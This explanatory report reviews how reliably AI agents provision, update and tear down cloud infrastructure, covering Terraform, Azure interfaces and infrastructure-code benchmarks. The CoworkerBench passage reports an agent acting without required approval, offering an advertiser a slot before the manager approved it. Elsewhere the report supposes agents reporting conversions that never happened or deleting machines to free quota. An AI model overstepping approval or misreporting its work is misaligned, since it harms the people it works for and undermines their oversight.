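# How reliably AI agents create, update and delete cloud infrastructure

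## How agents change cloud resources and how success is scored

Cloud infrastructure is computing equipment that a customer rents from a provider such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google and sets up over the internet. The customer creates and configures resources, which are anything the provider lets a customer manage, such as a virtual machine, a disk, a network or a database. Engineers have long done this work by hand or with scripts, and AI agents now do some of it. An agent is a large language model that repeatedly issues a command, a piece of code or a click and reads the result. *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists agent services for operating and troubleshooting cloud systems from all three of those providers.

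The reliability of these agents depends heavily on the kind of change they make and how one measures success, so both need fairly exact definitions.

### What a virtual machine depends on

A virtual machine, or VM, is a computer that exists as software on a provider's server, with its own operating system and a share of the server's processors and memory. Microsoft's *Compile a checklist for creating an Azure Virtual Machine* says that a VM on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, also needs disks, a virtual network, a network interface, a security group and an IP address. The network interface is the VM's virtual network card, and it sits in a subnet, which is a slice of the private network's addresses. The security group is a set of firewall rules that control which traffic may enter and leave. Each of these is a separate resource with its own name, and some are billed separately. Microsoft warns that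 network addresses and subnets "aren't trivial to change" once they exist.

Providers also set quotas, which limit how much a customer may hold. Microsoft's *Check vCPU quotas* describes two limits on virtual processors, one for a whole region and one for each family of VM sizes. Azure refuses any deployment that would exceed either, and machines the customer has switched off still count toward them. A well-formed request can therefore fail for reasons that don't appear in it. In December 2025, icogz Technologies Ltd, an Azure customer, posted about a "QuotaExceeded" error it received because its subscription lacked the eight virtual cores that its chosen machine size required.

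### Four ways to make the same call

Every change to a resource ends as a call to the provider's API (application programming interface), the set of requests that the provider's servers accept. On Azure, a service named Resource Manager receives these calls. According to Microsoft, it checks who the caller is and what the caller may do, then forwards the request to the relevant service. *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) compares the API layer to the system calls of an operating system, because any task the cloud allows must eventually turn into API calls.

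Few people write those calls directly. They use one of four interfaces, and so do agents.

- A software development kit (SDK) is a library for a language such as Python. The agent writes a program, and one line of it may stand for several API requests.
- A command line interface (CLI) accepts typed commands, such as `az vm create` on Azure.
- Infrastructure as code consists of files that describe the wanted resources. A tool, most often Terraform, works out which API calls would produce them and makes those calls.
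- The web console is the provider's graphical website. The agent works from screenshots or a text outline of the page, and clicks.

The choice of interface affects the feedback an agent gets. Yang and colleagues note that code and commands return precise feedback, such as return codes and error logs, while a website's error messages are harder to interpret. The choice also affects how often agents succeed, and a comparison on Azure VMs has measured by how much. The provider handles the call the same way whichever interface the agent uses, so deleting a disk through a website has the same effect as deleting it with Terraform. The call specifies the change but not the reason for it. Li and colleagues regard this as the basic weakness of the arrangement, because the caller knows the intent but only the provider knows the state of the shared resources.

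### One request through the loop

Suppose a user types "create a VM with a public address" to an agent that can use the Azure command line. The request doesn't specify the region, the size, the operating system, or which traffic the firewall should allow. The agent has to ask for these details or choose them itself.

Microsoft's *Tutorial* on Linux VMs contains roughly the commands an agent would write. `az group create` makes a resource group, a container for related resources, in a region. Then `az vm create` takes the group, a machine name, an operating system image, an administrator username and an option for the public address. The command leaves out the subnet, network interface and disk because Azure creates whatever is missing. It also leaves out the machine's size, so the customer gets and pays for the default.

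A few minutes later, the reply arrives with the machine's identifier, region, public address and the line `"powerState": "VM running"`. The software around the model adds this text to the model's input, and the model produces the next action. The agent may stop there. A more careful agent would query the machine's state separately and try to log in, because "VM running" is fairly weak evidence that the machine is usable. According to Microsoft, a power state describes the machine from the standpoint of the hypervisor, the software that runs VMs on the physical server. A machine can be "running" while nobody can reach it.

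When the call fails, the agent gets an error and has to decide how to respond. Some errors are easy to fix. One sample command in Microsoft's tutorial misspells the Ubuntu image name as "ubnutu". An agent that copied it would presumably get an error about a missing image and could find the right name with one search. Rewording the command won't fix a quota error. Microsoft advises customers who need more cores to request an increase or delete VMs they no longer need, so an agent that starts with a creation task and follows the documentation could end up deleting machines. Other errors have unclear causes. Li and colleagues point out that a rejected operation may reflect out-of-date information, a hidden dependency, exhausted quota or somebody else's operation in progress, and the caller has to infer which.

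With infrastructure as code, the agent instead writes configuration files, previews the changes in Terraform, and only then deploys them. In Microsoft's *Quickstart* for Terraform, these files define the VM together with its virtual network, subnet and public address.

### Updating, replacing and tearing down

Creating a resource leaves more room for error than changing an existing one. Changes fall into two classes, and it is often unclear from the user's wording which one applies.

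An in-place update changes a resource without replacing it. For example, a VM that gains a second disk keeps its identity, first disk and address. Some in-place updates still cause disruption, such as resizing a running VM, which reboots it. According to Microsoft, if the new size is unavailable on the VM's current hardware, the customer must first deallocate the VM, which may wipe its temporary disk and will change its public address unless that address is static.

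A replacement, used when the provider offers no other way to make a change, destroys the resource and creates a new one. The standard example is turning an ordinary Azure VM into a spot VM, which runs on spare capacity at a discount. Microsoft's *Use Azure Spot Virtual Machines* explains that Azure can evict spot VMs at 30 seconds' notice and doesn't guarantee their availability. Customers can't toggle the spot setting on an existing VM, although it looks like a pricing option. When sgrIRL (2019) asked how to do so on Microsoft's forum, in *Convert existing VM to azure-spot*, a Microsoft employee answered that customers can set it only at creation. Yang and colleagues still treated the change as a replacement in 2025, and in August 2026 Microsoft gave the same rule for scale sets, which are groups of VMs managed together.

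Other users in sgrIRL's thread found ways to do it by hand. One is to shut the machine down, take a snapshot of its disk, make a new disk from the snapshot and create a spot VM on that disk. A 2023 script also takes snapshots but reuses the original disks. It deletes the old VM, creates the new one and reattaches the data disks. No machine exists between the deletion and the creation, and the creation can fail because spot VMs need a separate quota and spare capacity. An agent working through an SDK, the command line or the console has to carry out each step itself. With Terraform, the agent edits one attribute in a file and Terraform carries out the replacement. *The lifecycle Meta-Argument*, by Terraform's maker HashiCorp, says that Terraform destroys the old resource before creating the new one by default. Terraform builds the new machine from the file and does not copy the old one, so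 a one-word edit can erase the contents of a disk.

Teardown, the deliberate deletion of resources that are no longer wanted, can remove too little or too much. According to Microsoft, deleting an Azure VM leaves its disks, network interfaces and public IP addresses in place by default, and the disks continue to cost money. Deleting a resource group, by contrast, deletes everything in it, and the tutorial's command for this includes `--yes`, which skips the confirmation prompt.

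Engineers use the term "blast radius" for how much else a change affects if it is wrong. Deleting the wrong VM removes one machine and breaks whatever relied on it. Deleting the wrong resource group removes every resource in it and may also break resources in other groups, such as a web application that depends on a database in the deleted group.

### State, drift and the plan

Updating or deleting resources requires accurate knowledge of what already exists, while creating them mostly doesn't. Cloud state consists of the resources that exist at a given moment, how their owners have configured them and how they depend on one another. An agent knows only the parts it has queried, and that knowledge goes out of date. Azure offers some protection. Microsoft says that if two operations try to update the same resource at the same moment, one succeeds and the other gets an error, after which the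 caller can check the resource again and decide whether to retry. An agent acting on an hour-old list of resources would not get this error.

Terraform records the resources it manages in a state file. Drift is a mismatch between the real resources and those the infrastructure code describes. HashiCorp's *Detecting and Managing Drift with Terraform* lists causes such as failed resources, manual changes and changes by other automation tools, and an agent with a command line is another such tool.

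HashiCorp's *Manage resource drift* shows how easily cloud resources can drift from Terraform's files. In its example, Terraform creates a server on Amazon's cloud with a firewall group that allows remote login on port 22. Somebody then uses Amazon's command line to attach a second group, which opens port 8080 for web traffic. The command replaces the server's whole list of groups, so it also removes the first group, and nobody can log in. Terraform's files still describe the old arrangement. An ordinary Terraform run would try to restore it, which would bring back remote login but also undo the intended change. HashiCorp fixes this by listing both groups in the files and applying them. Terraform cannot detect drift in resources it doesn't manage.

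The main protection against surprises of this sort is the plan. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, Terraform reads the current state of the existing resources, compares it with the files and proposes the actions that would make the two match. The output lists the changes to each resource and ends with a count. In the firewall example, once both groups are in the files, the last line is "Plan: 0 to add, 1 to change, 0 to destroy." A plan would also show a replacement before it happened, whereas the `az` commands above act without a preview. By default, according to HashiCorp's *Terraform workflow for provisioning infrastructure*, the `apply` command creates a fresh plan and asks for confirmation, but the user can tell it to skip the question. If somebody alters the resources after an engineer has looked at a preview, applying the files may have a different effect from the one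 the engineer saw, so HashiCorp recommends checking the final plan again.

### Counting successes

A test of an agent needs a rule for what counts as solving a task. The rule might require only that the requested VM exists, or that it has the right settings, or that nothing else has changed, so the same run can pass under one rule and fail under another. Three scores are common. Pass@1 is the share of tasks the agent solves in a single attempt, pass@k is the share it solves at least once in k attempts, and pass^k is the share it solves in all k attempts.

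An agent that solves a task 90% of the time has a pass@1 of 90%. If its attempts are independent, the chance of three failures in a row is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001, so pass@3 is 99.9%. The chance of three successes in a row is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, so pass^3 is 72.9%. In general, for independent attempts with success rate p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k.

All three numbers describe the same agent, and which one matters depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. Pass@k suits work where somebody can inspect the attempts and discard the bad ones, such as drafts of a Terraform file that nobody has applied. A failed attempt on live resources has already taken effect, so an operator who hands over the same kind of change every week cares about something closer to pass^k.

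Similar arithmetic applies within a single attempt. If a task needs every step to succeed, and each step independently succeeds 98% of the time, then a 10-step task succeeds 82% of the time (0.98^10) and a 50-step task succeeds 36% of the time (0.98^50). On these assumptions, an interface that needs many small actions is at a disadvantage even if each action is quite reliable.

The assumptions don't hold very well, however. Attempts are not independent, mainly because tasks differ in difficulty. If an agent always solves half of its tasks and never solves the other half, its pass@1, pass@3 and pass^3 are all 50%, but the formulas would give 87.5% for pass@3 and 12.5% for pass^3. Real agents tend to fall somewhere between this case and full independence. Cloud work also links attempts in other ways. An exhausted quota will make all three fail, and an attempt that fails halfway can leave behind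 a network with the same name as one the next attempt tries to create. A test can reset the account between attempts, which isn't possible in production.

Steps also depend on one another, which can help or hurt an agent. Yang and colleagues found that agents that wrote code or commands could sometimes use a clear error message to repair a failed step, so one failure does not always end the task. Their web console agent, however, often got stuck in a loop of repeated failures because of an earlier wrong step. The 36% is therefore a reason to expect trouble with long tasks, but it is a poor forecast.

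*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, November 2026) shows how wide the gap between the measures can be for current models. It tests general office work rather than cloud work, so its percentages don't directly measure how well agents manage VMs. An agent spends a simulated workday in one of 60 occupations, with other language models playing its colleagues, and must pass every check on the day's task. The benchmark includes only tasks that at least one of four models had failed at least once, which probably lowers the scores.

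The best agent, OpenAI's Astra 6.2 at its highest reasoning effort, solved 68.2% of the 100 tasks on a single run. On the 94 tasks with three graded runs, it solved 84.0% at least once and 50.0% every time. If every run had an independent 68.2% chance of success, those figures would have been 96.8% and 31.7%, so runs of the same task tended to have similar results. The agent still solved 32 of the 94 tasks on some runs but not others, and in 16 of those 32, it did something the task prohibited on a failing run. In one task, the agent had to rearrange a television schedule. It passed every check on one run. On the other two, it offered an advertiser a new slot before the sales manager had approved it, and on one of these it later tried to withdraw the offer, which the advertiser had already received.

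## A comparison of four interfaces on Azure virtual machines

Yang and colleagues gave the same Azure VM tasks to four agents, each using a different interface, and released the results in June 2025. *Operating Systems Review* published their paper that August with the same numbers. Yang and colleagues call the study preliminary, and it is small, with eleven tasks and models from OpenAI's 2023 and 2024 generations. But it tested creation, in-place updates and a replacement through all four interfaces, so it shows fairly concretely where each one causes trouble.

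### The agents and their tasks

The SDK agent wrote Python programs, the CLI agent wrote shell scripts of Azure commands, and the infrastructure-as-code agent wrote Terraform files. All three used Azure Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for Azure customers, which ran on a version of GPT-4 tuned for Azure. The console agent used GPT-4o, a general-purpose model. Its software came from WorkArena, a set of tests for agents that do office work in a browser.

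The console agent differed from the three coding agents in its model and software as well as its interface, so any of these could explain a gap in their results. The coding agents all used the same model, which makes comparisons among them fairer.

The provisioning tasks were creating one VM, creating three VMs on the same network, and connecting three VMs to a load balancer, which spreads incoming traffic across machines. Each task had eight trials, with different prompts. A step was a single action, such as writing a program or clicking a button, and a trial failed if it took more than 100 steps.

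Two of the three update tasks changed a VM in place. One attached another disk, and the other turned on boot diagnostics, which record what a machine does as it starts. The third task was the change from standard to spot. In five further tasks, called monitoring tasks, the agents only looked up information, such as whether a VM was running, its public address, the size and type of its disks, or a map of the dependencies between resources. The paper doesn't report the number of update or monitoring trials. No task tested teardown, so the only deletion in the study was part of the change to spot.

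### Scores and steps

The percentages below are success rates. The step counts are averages, which for provisioning cover successful trials only.

| Agent | Provisioning | Steps | Updates | Steps | Monitoring | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDK | 67% | 4.5 | 67% | 2.0 | 80% | 1.25 |
| CLI | 100% | 1.6 | 67% | 3.0 | 80% | 1.0 |
| Infrastructure as code | 100% | 2.0 | 33% | 5.0 | 40% | 2.5 |
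| Web console | 33% | 46.0 | 67% | 20.0 | 100% | 2.75 |

In provisioning, the CLI agent usually needed a single command, and the Terraform agent needed two steps, one to write the file and one to deploy it. The console agent took 46 steps, about 29 times the CLI agent's average of 1.6. The real difference is probably larger, because the console agent got stuck once a task involved three machines. Its 46 steps therefore presumably cover creating one VM, whereas the CLI agent's average includes the bigger tasks.

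The monitoring scores matter because an agent has to read the cloud state before it can safely change anything. The console agent did best, but some information exists only in the console, such as Azure's dashboard of outages and planned maintenance. If one of the five tasks needed such information, the CLI and SDK agents' 80% would reflect a missing feature rather than unreliability. The Terraform agent did worst. It sometimes wrote code in a language other than Terraform's or called methods that no longer worked, and it took as many as eight steps to fetch disk details that the CLI agent got in one. Terraform provides little information about the live condition of resources, so its low score is probably mostly due to a poor match between tool and task.

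### Why the agents failed

Yang and colleagues describe the causes of failure without counting them. The coding agents often gave a resource the wrong attributes or ran commands in an invalid order. Creating a network interface before its subnet would be an example of an invalid order. The console agent misclicked or could not find the right sequence of clicks. More machines meant more pages and more chances of error, and on the harder provisioning tasks the agent kept failing until it reached the step limit. A script for three VMs is barely longer than a script for one, so adding machines made tasks less difficult for the coding agents than for the console agent. The SDK agent still scored only 67%, and Yang and colleagues don't say where it failed.

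Agents also completed more tasks when the prompt included hints about the task and instructions for the interface. Without scores for each prompt, it is hard to tell how the agents would have handled an ordinary user's one-line request.

Updates brought the different problem of finding out what already existed. Terraform's state file should have helped, but it was too long for the model's context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), so the agent worked from an incomplete picture. The paper's guess is that longer windows would raise the Terraform agent's 33%. The CLI and SDK agents had to run extra commands to retrieve the state, and each one was another chance for an error.

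### The change from standard to spot

An agent that mistakes this change for an in-place update will try to set the machine's priority to "Spot", and Azure will reject the request. A user of Pulumi, another infrastructure-as-code tool, reported this problem in *any pointers on setting up a spot instance vm with azure nat*, a thread in Pulumi's community chat. Azure had returned an error stating that the value "cannot be applied to the Virtual Machine" because the machine had been created without a specified priority. The user asked whether Pulumi should have replaced the machine instead. Another participant thought that ideally it should, and suspected that Azure's published API description lacked the necessary annotation. Infrastructure as code helps with a replacement only if the tool can detect that the change requires one.

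In the experiment, the SDK, CLI and console agents had to work through three steps:

1. Save an image of the existing VM.
2. Destroy the VM.
3. Create a spot VM from the saved image.

All three agents failed at the first step. Yang and colleagues don't report the error or the condition of the VMs afterwards. Since saving comes before destroying, the original VMs presumably survived if the agents stopped there.

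Another way to move an existing VM to spot pricing was to delete it, keep its disk and create a spot VM on that disk, as a Microsoft employee suggested in reply to Souza (2021) on Microsoft's forum. The employee said the console could not do this, but a user in sgrIRL's thread had listed twelve console steps for a similar route a year earlier, so an agent that searched for instructions would have found contradictory ones.

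It could also have found faulty ones. The 2023 script in the same thread converts a VM only if the VM has extensions (add-ons that Azure installs on a machine) and the user has added a "force" option. On a VM without extensions, the script skips the conversion and gives no error. An agent that assumed no error meant success would report a change that never happened.

The last step, creating a new spot VM, takes one command, as Microsoft's *Deploy Azure Spot Virtual Machines using the Azure CLI* shows. But Microsoft doesn't offer spot pricing for its B-series sizes, and an agent that copied the size of a B-series machine might learn this only after deleting the original. The agent also has to choose what happens if Azure evicts the VM. The default is to keep the disks, and the alternative is to delete them along with the VM.

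The Terraform agent only had to change one attribute, and Terraform handled the other steps. Yang and colleagues count this in Terraform's favour, and the agent did have fewer steps to get wrong. But the comparison may not be like for like, because saving an image is meant to keep what is on the disk, and Terraform's default replacement doesn't do that. Pulumi's documentation for one of its Linux VM resources says the resource can't attach an existing operating system disk and suggests capturing an image instead. A user who wanted to keep the disk's contents would then face the same step at which the other three agents failed.

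The paper doesn't report whether the evaluation checked that the old data survived. If it checked only for a spot VM, the Terraform agent may have passed by discarding data the other agents were trying to keep. Losing that data would be fine on a machine running disposable batch jobs but disastrous on a database server. The paper uses the spot change as an example of why an agent should warn users about side effects before acting.

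### How much eleven tasks can establish

Every provisioning and update score is a multiple of one third, and every monitoring score is a multiple of one fifth. Scoring each of the 24 trials separately (eight trials for each of three tasks) could easily have produced scores such as 63% or 71%. Each score is therefore probably the share of tasks passed, with each task counted as either a pass or a fail. The other possibility is that every task had the same outcome on all eight trials, which seems unlikely for models of that period.

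The CLI agent's 100% could describe either a very reliable agent or a rather unreliable one, because the rule for turning eight trials into one result is missing. Assuming independent trials, an agent that succeeds 30% of the time would have a 94% chance of passing a task if one success in eight were enough. If all eight trials had to succeed, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time would have only a 43% chance of passing.

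Scoring by task also lets us guess which updates each agent passed. The SDK, CLI and console agents failed the spot change, so their 67% would mean they passed both in-place updates. The Terraform agent handled the spot change, so its 33% would mean it failed both. If so, the ranking depends on the mix of tasks. With two replacements and one in-place update, the same strengths would have put Terraform ahead by 67% to 33%.

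The samples are too small to support a ranking anyway. A 95% Wilson interval gives the range of underlying success rates reasonably consistent with a small count. It runs from about 21% to 94% for two successes in three, and from about 6% to 79% for one in three. Even three successes in three are compatible with a rate as low as 44%. Treating the results as 24 independent trials would narrow the range for a 67% score to between 47% and 82%, but it would wrongly count eight wordings of one request as eight different tasks.

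Because all the agents attempted the same tasks, one can also compare them in pairs. An exact McNemar test uses only the tasks on which two agents had different outcomes, and calculates how likely a split at least that uneven would be if neither agent were better. If one agent succeeded on all three tasks and the other failed them all, the p-value would be 2 × (1/2)^3, or 0.25. With five such tasks it would be 0.063. An agent would need six out of six to get below the usual threshold of 0.05, so no outcome on three update tasks or five monitoring tasks could have been statistically significant.

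The console agent's trouble with provisioning is more believable than the update ranking because the step counts could explain it. The paper also concludes that infrastructure as code excels at large-scale updates. This may well be true, but the experiments included no large-scale updates, and the Terraform agent had the lowest update score.

*ANI-Gamut* (Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues, 2026) reports a better-controlled experiment on networks. It kept the model, prompt and step limit the same and changed only the interface through which an agent configured an emulated network. One task was to add two sites to a customer's network, move two and remove one. With a raw command shell, the agent failed on all six runs, each time setting up about 85% of the required connections before reaching the 40-step limit. It succeeded on all six (p = 0.031), and needed only three steps, when the interface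 accepted a structured request and made the individual changes itself.

This resembles Terraform's handling of the spot change, where software also carries out the intermediate steps. Bracciale and colleagues caution that the structured interface had built-in features such as validation and rollback, and that their experiment doesn't separate the effects of these features. On an easier task with 20 runs per interface, the agent succeeded in 20% of runs with a raw shell and 35% with a restricted command line, and the intervals overlapped. The choice of interface can matter a great deal, but the size of its effect on VMs is still unknown.

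### Whether seeing the cloud state helps

The console agent scored 67% on updates and 33% on provisioning. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the console's display of a VM's existing settings. That is plausible, but the update tasks were also shorter (20 steps against 46), which leaves less room for misclicks. The CLI and SDK agents also scored 67% on updates without such a display.

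Project Vera's *The quest for AI Agents as DevOps* (2026), a February blog post about the same results, puts the point more strongly. It says that the CLI and SDK agents "struggled" with updates, often because they issued commands without first checking the existing configuration, and that the CLI agent's speed advantage "collapsed". The post contrasts the console agent's 67% with Terraform's 33% but leaves out the CLI and SDK agents' scores, which tie with the console's. The CLI agent also needed 3 steps for updates, compared with the console agent's 20. The authors watched these runs and may be right about why some failed, but their table doesn't support the claim that the console agent did better than the CLI and SDK agents.

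Other experiments support the idea more firmly. Bracciale and colleagues cite OperAID, a 2026 test in which an agent repaired the core software of a 5G network. Giving the agent read-only tools for inspecting the system's state, without changing how it could act, raised its success rate from 11% to 61%.

The best evidence on Terraform comes from a follow-up with the same lead author, *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025). It covers 372 cases of drift on Amazon's cloud, across five public projects. In each case, somebody had changed resources outside Terraform, and an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to edit the Terraform files to match. A basic agent relied on the raw output of Terraform's plan command, which overflowed its context window. The software then summarised the conversation and lost useful details. The agent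 sometimes concluded that it should apply the old files, which would have undone the change it was supposed to record.

NSync, the paper's own system, gives the agent a short report of only the resources that have drifted, along with a cleaned-up log of the changes and notes from earlier repairs. It raised the single-attempt success rate from 49% to 80%. Much of the improvement seems to come from the short report. On one project, removing it cut the share of cases solved within three attempts from 98% to 60%, close to the basic agent's 57%.

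These results give some reason to doubt that longer context windows would fix the Terraform agent. The basic agent solved 64% of cases within three attempts on a project with 74 resources and 72% on one with 1,930 resources, though the larger project had only 18 cases. Yang, Guan and colleagues attribute the difficulty to how the code is organised as well as to irrelevant text in the context. A longer window would stop the overflow but leave the irrelevant text in place. Li and colleagues likewise argue for showing each agent only the resources relevant to its job, because a full view exposes it to other people's failures and half-finished changes.

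### Newer models

The models in the study are now several generations old. By August 2026, Azure hosted GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tests both. Context windows have also grown. GPT-4 launched in 2023 with versions that accepted about 8,000 and 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and by 2025 several leading models accepted about a million.

Newer agents also seem more likely to inspect a system before changing it. *SREGym* (2026) tested agents on repairs in Kubernetes, which runs applications across many machines. The agents ran about 19 to 28 read-only commands before their first attempt at a fix. Diagnosing a fault requires more reading than attaching a disk, so this doesn't show how they would approach a routine update. Agents still have difficulty with web consoles. In *GUIOpsBench* (2026), which tested seven models, the highest average success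 rate was 13.7% for agents working only from screenshots and 50.1% with a method called TrajMAS.

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the eleven tasks on newer models. The February blog post restates the 2025 results, and Li and colleagues, who include one of the study's authors, cite the study but don't rerun it. Project Vera, the team behind the post, now builds simulated digital systems for training agents, starting with the cloud. Current models would probably make far fewer mistakes with attributes and command syntax. The spot change would still involve deleting a machine, though, and even a stronger model would need information from the user or the environment to determine whether the old disk matters.

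## Tests of infrastructure code that agents write

The Terraform agent in the Azure comparison scored 100% on provisioning and 33% on updates, but there were only three tasks of each kind. The larger tests of infrastructure code all use Amazon's cloud, AWS. Their scores range from about 1% to 100%, largely because the tests differ in what counts as a pass and how much help the model gets.

### Five checks that code can pass

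Infrastructure code can be right in five senses, which form a rough ladder:

1. The code is valid. It follows the language's grammar, and every setting in it appears in the schema, the official list of what each type of resource accepts. The command `terraform validate` checks this.
2. It yields a plan. Terraform can work out which resources it would create. A file that declares a variable but never gives it a value can be valid and still fail here.
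3. It deploys. AWS accepts the calls and the resources come into existence. An outdated identifier for a machine image may cause trouble only at this point.
4. It matches the request, with the resources and settings the user wanted.
5. It is secure. For example, it doesn't open remote login to the whole internet.

The ladder is only rough because code can match the user's request without being secure, or be secure without matching the request. Researchers tend to run the later checks only on code that passed the earlier ones, so a score of 75% for matching the request can mean 75% of the small share of code that got that far.

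IaC-Eval (Kon and colleagues, 2024) checks whether the code is valid, what its plan contains and whether it matches the request, but deploys nothing. *IaC Generation with LLMs* (Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues, 2025) and *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Jouini, 2026) each repaired IaC-Eval and reran it. *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced DPIaC-Eval, a benchmark that uses CloudFormation, AWS's own infrastructure language, and deploys the results. *SWE-InfraBench* (Tarasova, Balp-Straffon and colleagues, 2026) tested edits to existing code, and *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz, 2026) focused on security. *CloudBot* (Ódùnsī, Mohan and colleagues) presents a system that deploys small programs from their source code.

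| Test | Tasks | Valid | Plan | Deploys | Matches request | Secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IaC-Eval | 458 | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Nekrasov and colleagues | 458 | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Jouini | 186 | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Zhang and colleagues | 153 | yes | no | yes | 51 tasks | yes |
| Tarasova and colleagues | 100 | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Vargas and colleagues | 17 | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
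| Ódùnsī and colleagues | 3 | yes | yes | yes | program runs | no |

### IaC-Eval and its faulty answer key

GPT-4 solved 19.36% of the tasks in IaC-Eval on a single attempt, compared with 86.6% on a set of Python problems. The IaC-Eval figure is now mostly of historical interest because GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the benchmark had serious defects. Papers still quote the gap as evidence that infrastructure code is unusually hard for language models.

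Each IaC-Eval task comes with a reference program, which is meant to be a correct answer, and a policy, which is a short script that checks whether the generated code matches the request. When Nekrasov and colleagues ran the reference programs, only 59% passed the plan stage. The rest had problems such as syntax errors, missing files and outdated settings. The researchers also found that 117 of the 458 policies contained errors or were so strict that they accepted only the reference program's approach.

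A model's code is graded against the policies, so the broken reference programs don't lower its score directly. Some of those programs may have worked in 2024 and stopped working when Terraform's AWS schema changed. The strict policies are a bigger problem because they reject correct code that takes a different approach. GPT-4's score of 19.36% is therefore probably too low, but nobody seems to have rerun it on the corrected version.

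### Invented settings

Nekrasov and colleagues gave all 458 tasks to GPT-4o. Its code yielded a plan on 170 tasks (37.1%), and on 124 of those (27.1% of all tasks) it also matched the request. The programs that failed before they could be checked against the request contained 774 errors, of which 94.5% violated the schema and 1.5% were mistakes in Terraform's syntax. GPT-4o used an argument (a named setting) that the resource doesn't accept 326 times and left out a required argument 140 times.

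The researchers searched the change history of Terraform's AWS schema from 2017 to 2025 to check whether GPT-4o had learned these names before AWS or Terraform dropped them. Only 17 of the 326 rejected arguments were listed as deprecated. The other 309 and all 44 rejected resource types had apparently never existed. GPT-4o was inventing plausible names, so more recent training data would do little to help, but looking names up might.

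Adding the five most relevant passages of Terraform's documentation to each prompt raised the share of programs that yielded a plan from 37.2% to 70.2%. Retrieving facts from a knowledge graph, a database of which settings each resource requires and allows, raised it to 80.3%, and refinements of that method raised it to 84.2%. The best overall success rate, which also requires the program to match the request, was 62.6%. The prompts for that result averaged about 2,400 tokens, which is very short for a current model.

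Documentation had much less effect on whether working code matched the request. Without documentation, 72.9% of the programs that yielded a plan also passed the policy, compared with 75.3% with the best method. (The paper's abstract calls 75.3% the rate of technical validity, but its tables show that it is this share.) Nekrasov and colleagues conclude that models can become good "coders" but remain limited "architects".

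I'm not convinced that the flat rate shows this.

With the documentation, GPT-4o's code also reached the policy check on tasks where it would otherwise have failed earlier, and those tasks may be harder. On the 134 tasks where the code produced a plan both with and without the five passages, adding them improved the match with the request (p = 0.012). The knowledge graph did not significantly improve the match in the same kind of comparison.

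Some of the requests were also poor tests of understanding. One was for "a serverless MSK cluster with 3 broker nodes". MSK is Amazon's service for streaming data, and customers of its serverless version don't set the number of broker nodes, so no answer could have satisfied the whole request. GPT-4o produced an ordinary cluster, which the researchers classed as choosing the wrong resource.

### GPT-5.4 and requirements missing from the prompt

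Jouini updated 186 of the IaC-Eval tasks to current versions of Terraform and AWS's schema. GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, solved 62.4% of them on a single attempt without documentation, against 41.4% for GPT-4o. GPT-5.4's code also tended to get further before failing. Invalid code accounted for 76 of GPT-4o's 109 failures and 28 of GPT-5.4's 70. Another 28 of GPT-5.4's failures were valid code that Terraform could plan but that didn't match the request.

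With help, GPT-4o did better than GPT-5.4's 62.4%. It solved 70.4% with tools for looking up documentation, and 84.4% with up to three further attempts after seeing its errors. Jouini didn't test GPT-5.4 with the same help, but it would presumably score higher than GPT-4o.

The retries cut the number of invalid programs from 27 to 8 and the number of failed plans from 19 to 7. Mismatches with the request rose from 9 to 14, but more programs reached this last check, so the rise doesn't mean that the retries made the code worse.

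Jouini then showed GPT-4o the policies, and 11 of the 14 mismatches disappeared. The policies for those 11 tasks required particular names, such as a storage bucket called "example", that the prompts never mentioned. The other three mismatches came from faulty policies, two of which contradicted themselves. So none of the 14 is good evidence that GPT-4o misunderstood the request. Four other tasks needed a zip file that the test didn't supply.

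Companies have naming rules that agents can't guess, so the problem in the 11 cases can also arise in practice. The solution is to give the agent the rules, which even a stronger model would need.

### Deploying the code

A plan can still fail when Terraform applies it, and Zhang and colleagues measured the equivalent problem in CloudFormation. They chose CloudFormation partly because cleanup is easier. AWS groups everything a template creates into a "stack" that one command can delete, whereas a failed Terraform run may leave some resources behind.

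Their 153 tasks came from about 900 public templates. Of these, 465 passed the syntax check and 200 remained after a trial deployment. The researchers then had to fix problems such as missing networks and unfilled parameters. Templates written by people thus often failed to deploy in an empty account too, which is useful context for the models' scores.

Each model wrote a template, which then went through a format check, a schema check and a real deployment in an account with no existing resources. If the template failed, the model got up to two messages that named only the stage where it failed, then up to four with the full error text. The table gives the percentage of tasks for which each model produced a deployable template within a given number of rounds.

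| Model | 1 round | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 30.2 | 64.9 | 91.6 | 95.5 |
| Claude 3.7 | 26.8 | 66.7 | 86.9 | 92.8 |
| GPT-4o | 22.7 | 42.9 | 54.6 | 55.2 |
| Average of six models | 24.6 | 51.6 | 70.7 | 74.8 |

In the paper's headline result, both Claude models reached 98% within 25 rounds, with the help of hints from a cloud engineer who had the reference templates. The hints included an instruction to add a specific address range to a network. They added only a few percentage points for the Claude models, which had nearly finished without them, but raised GPT-4o from 55% to over 90%.

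These templates needed more rounds than Jouini's Terraform programs, most of which GPT-4o either fixed by the second attempt or never fixed. The templates were also longer, averaging 155 lines in the reference versions against 42 in IaC-Eval, and a live deployment can reveal errors that a Terraform plan can't. Keeping the whole conversation in the prompt reduced Claude 3.5's average from 5.41 rounds to 4.55. Without the full conversation, the model often reintroduced errors it had already fixed.

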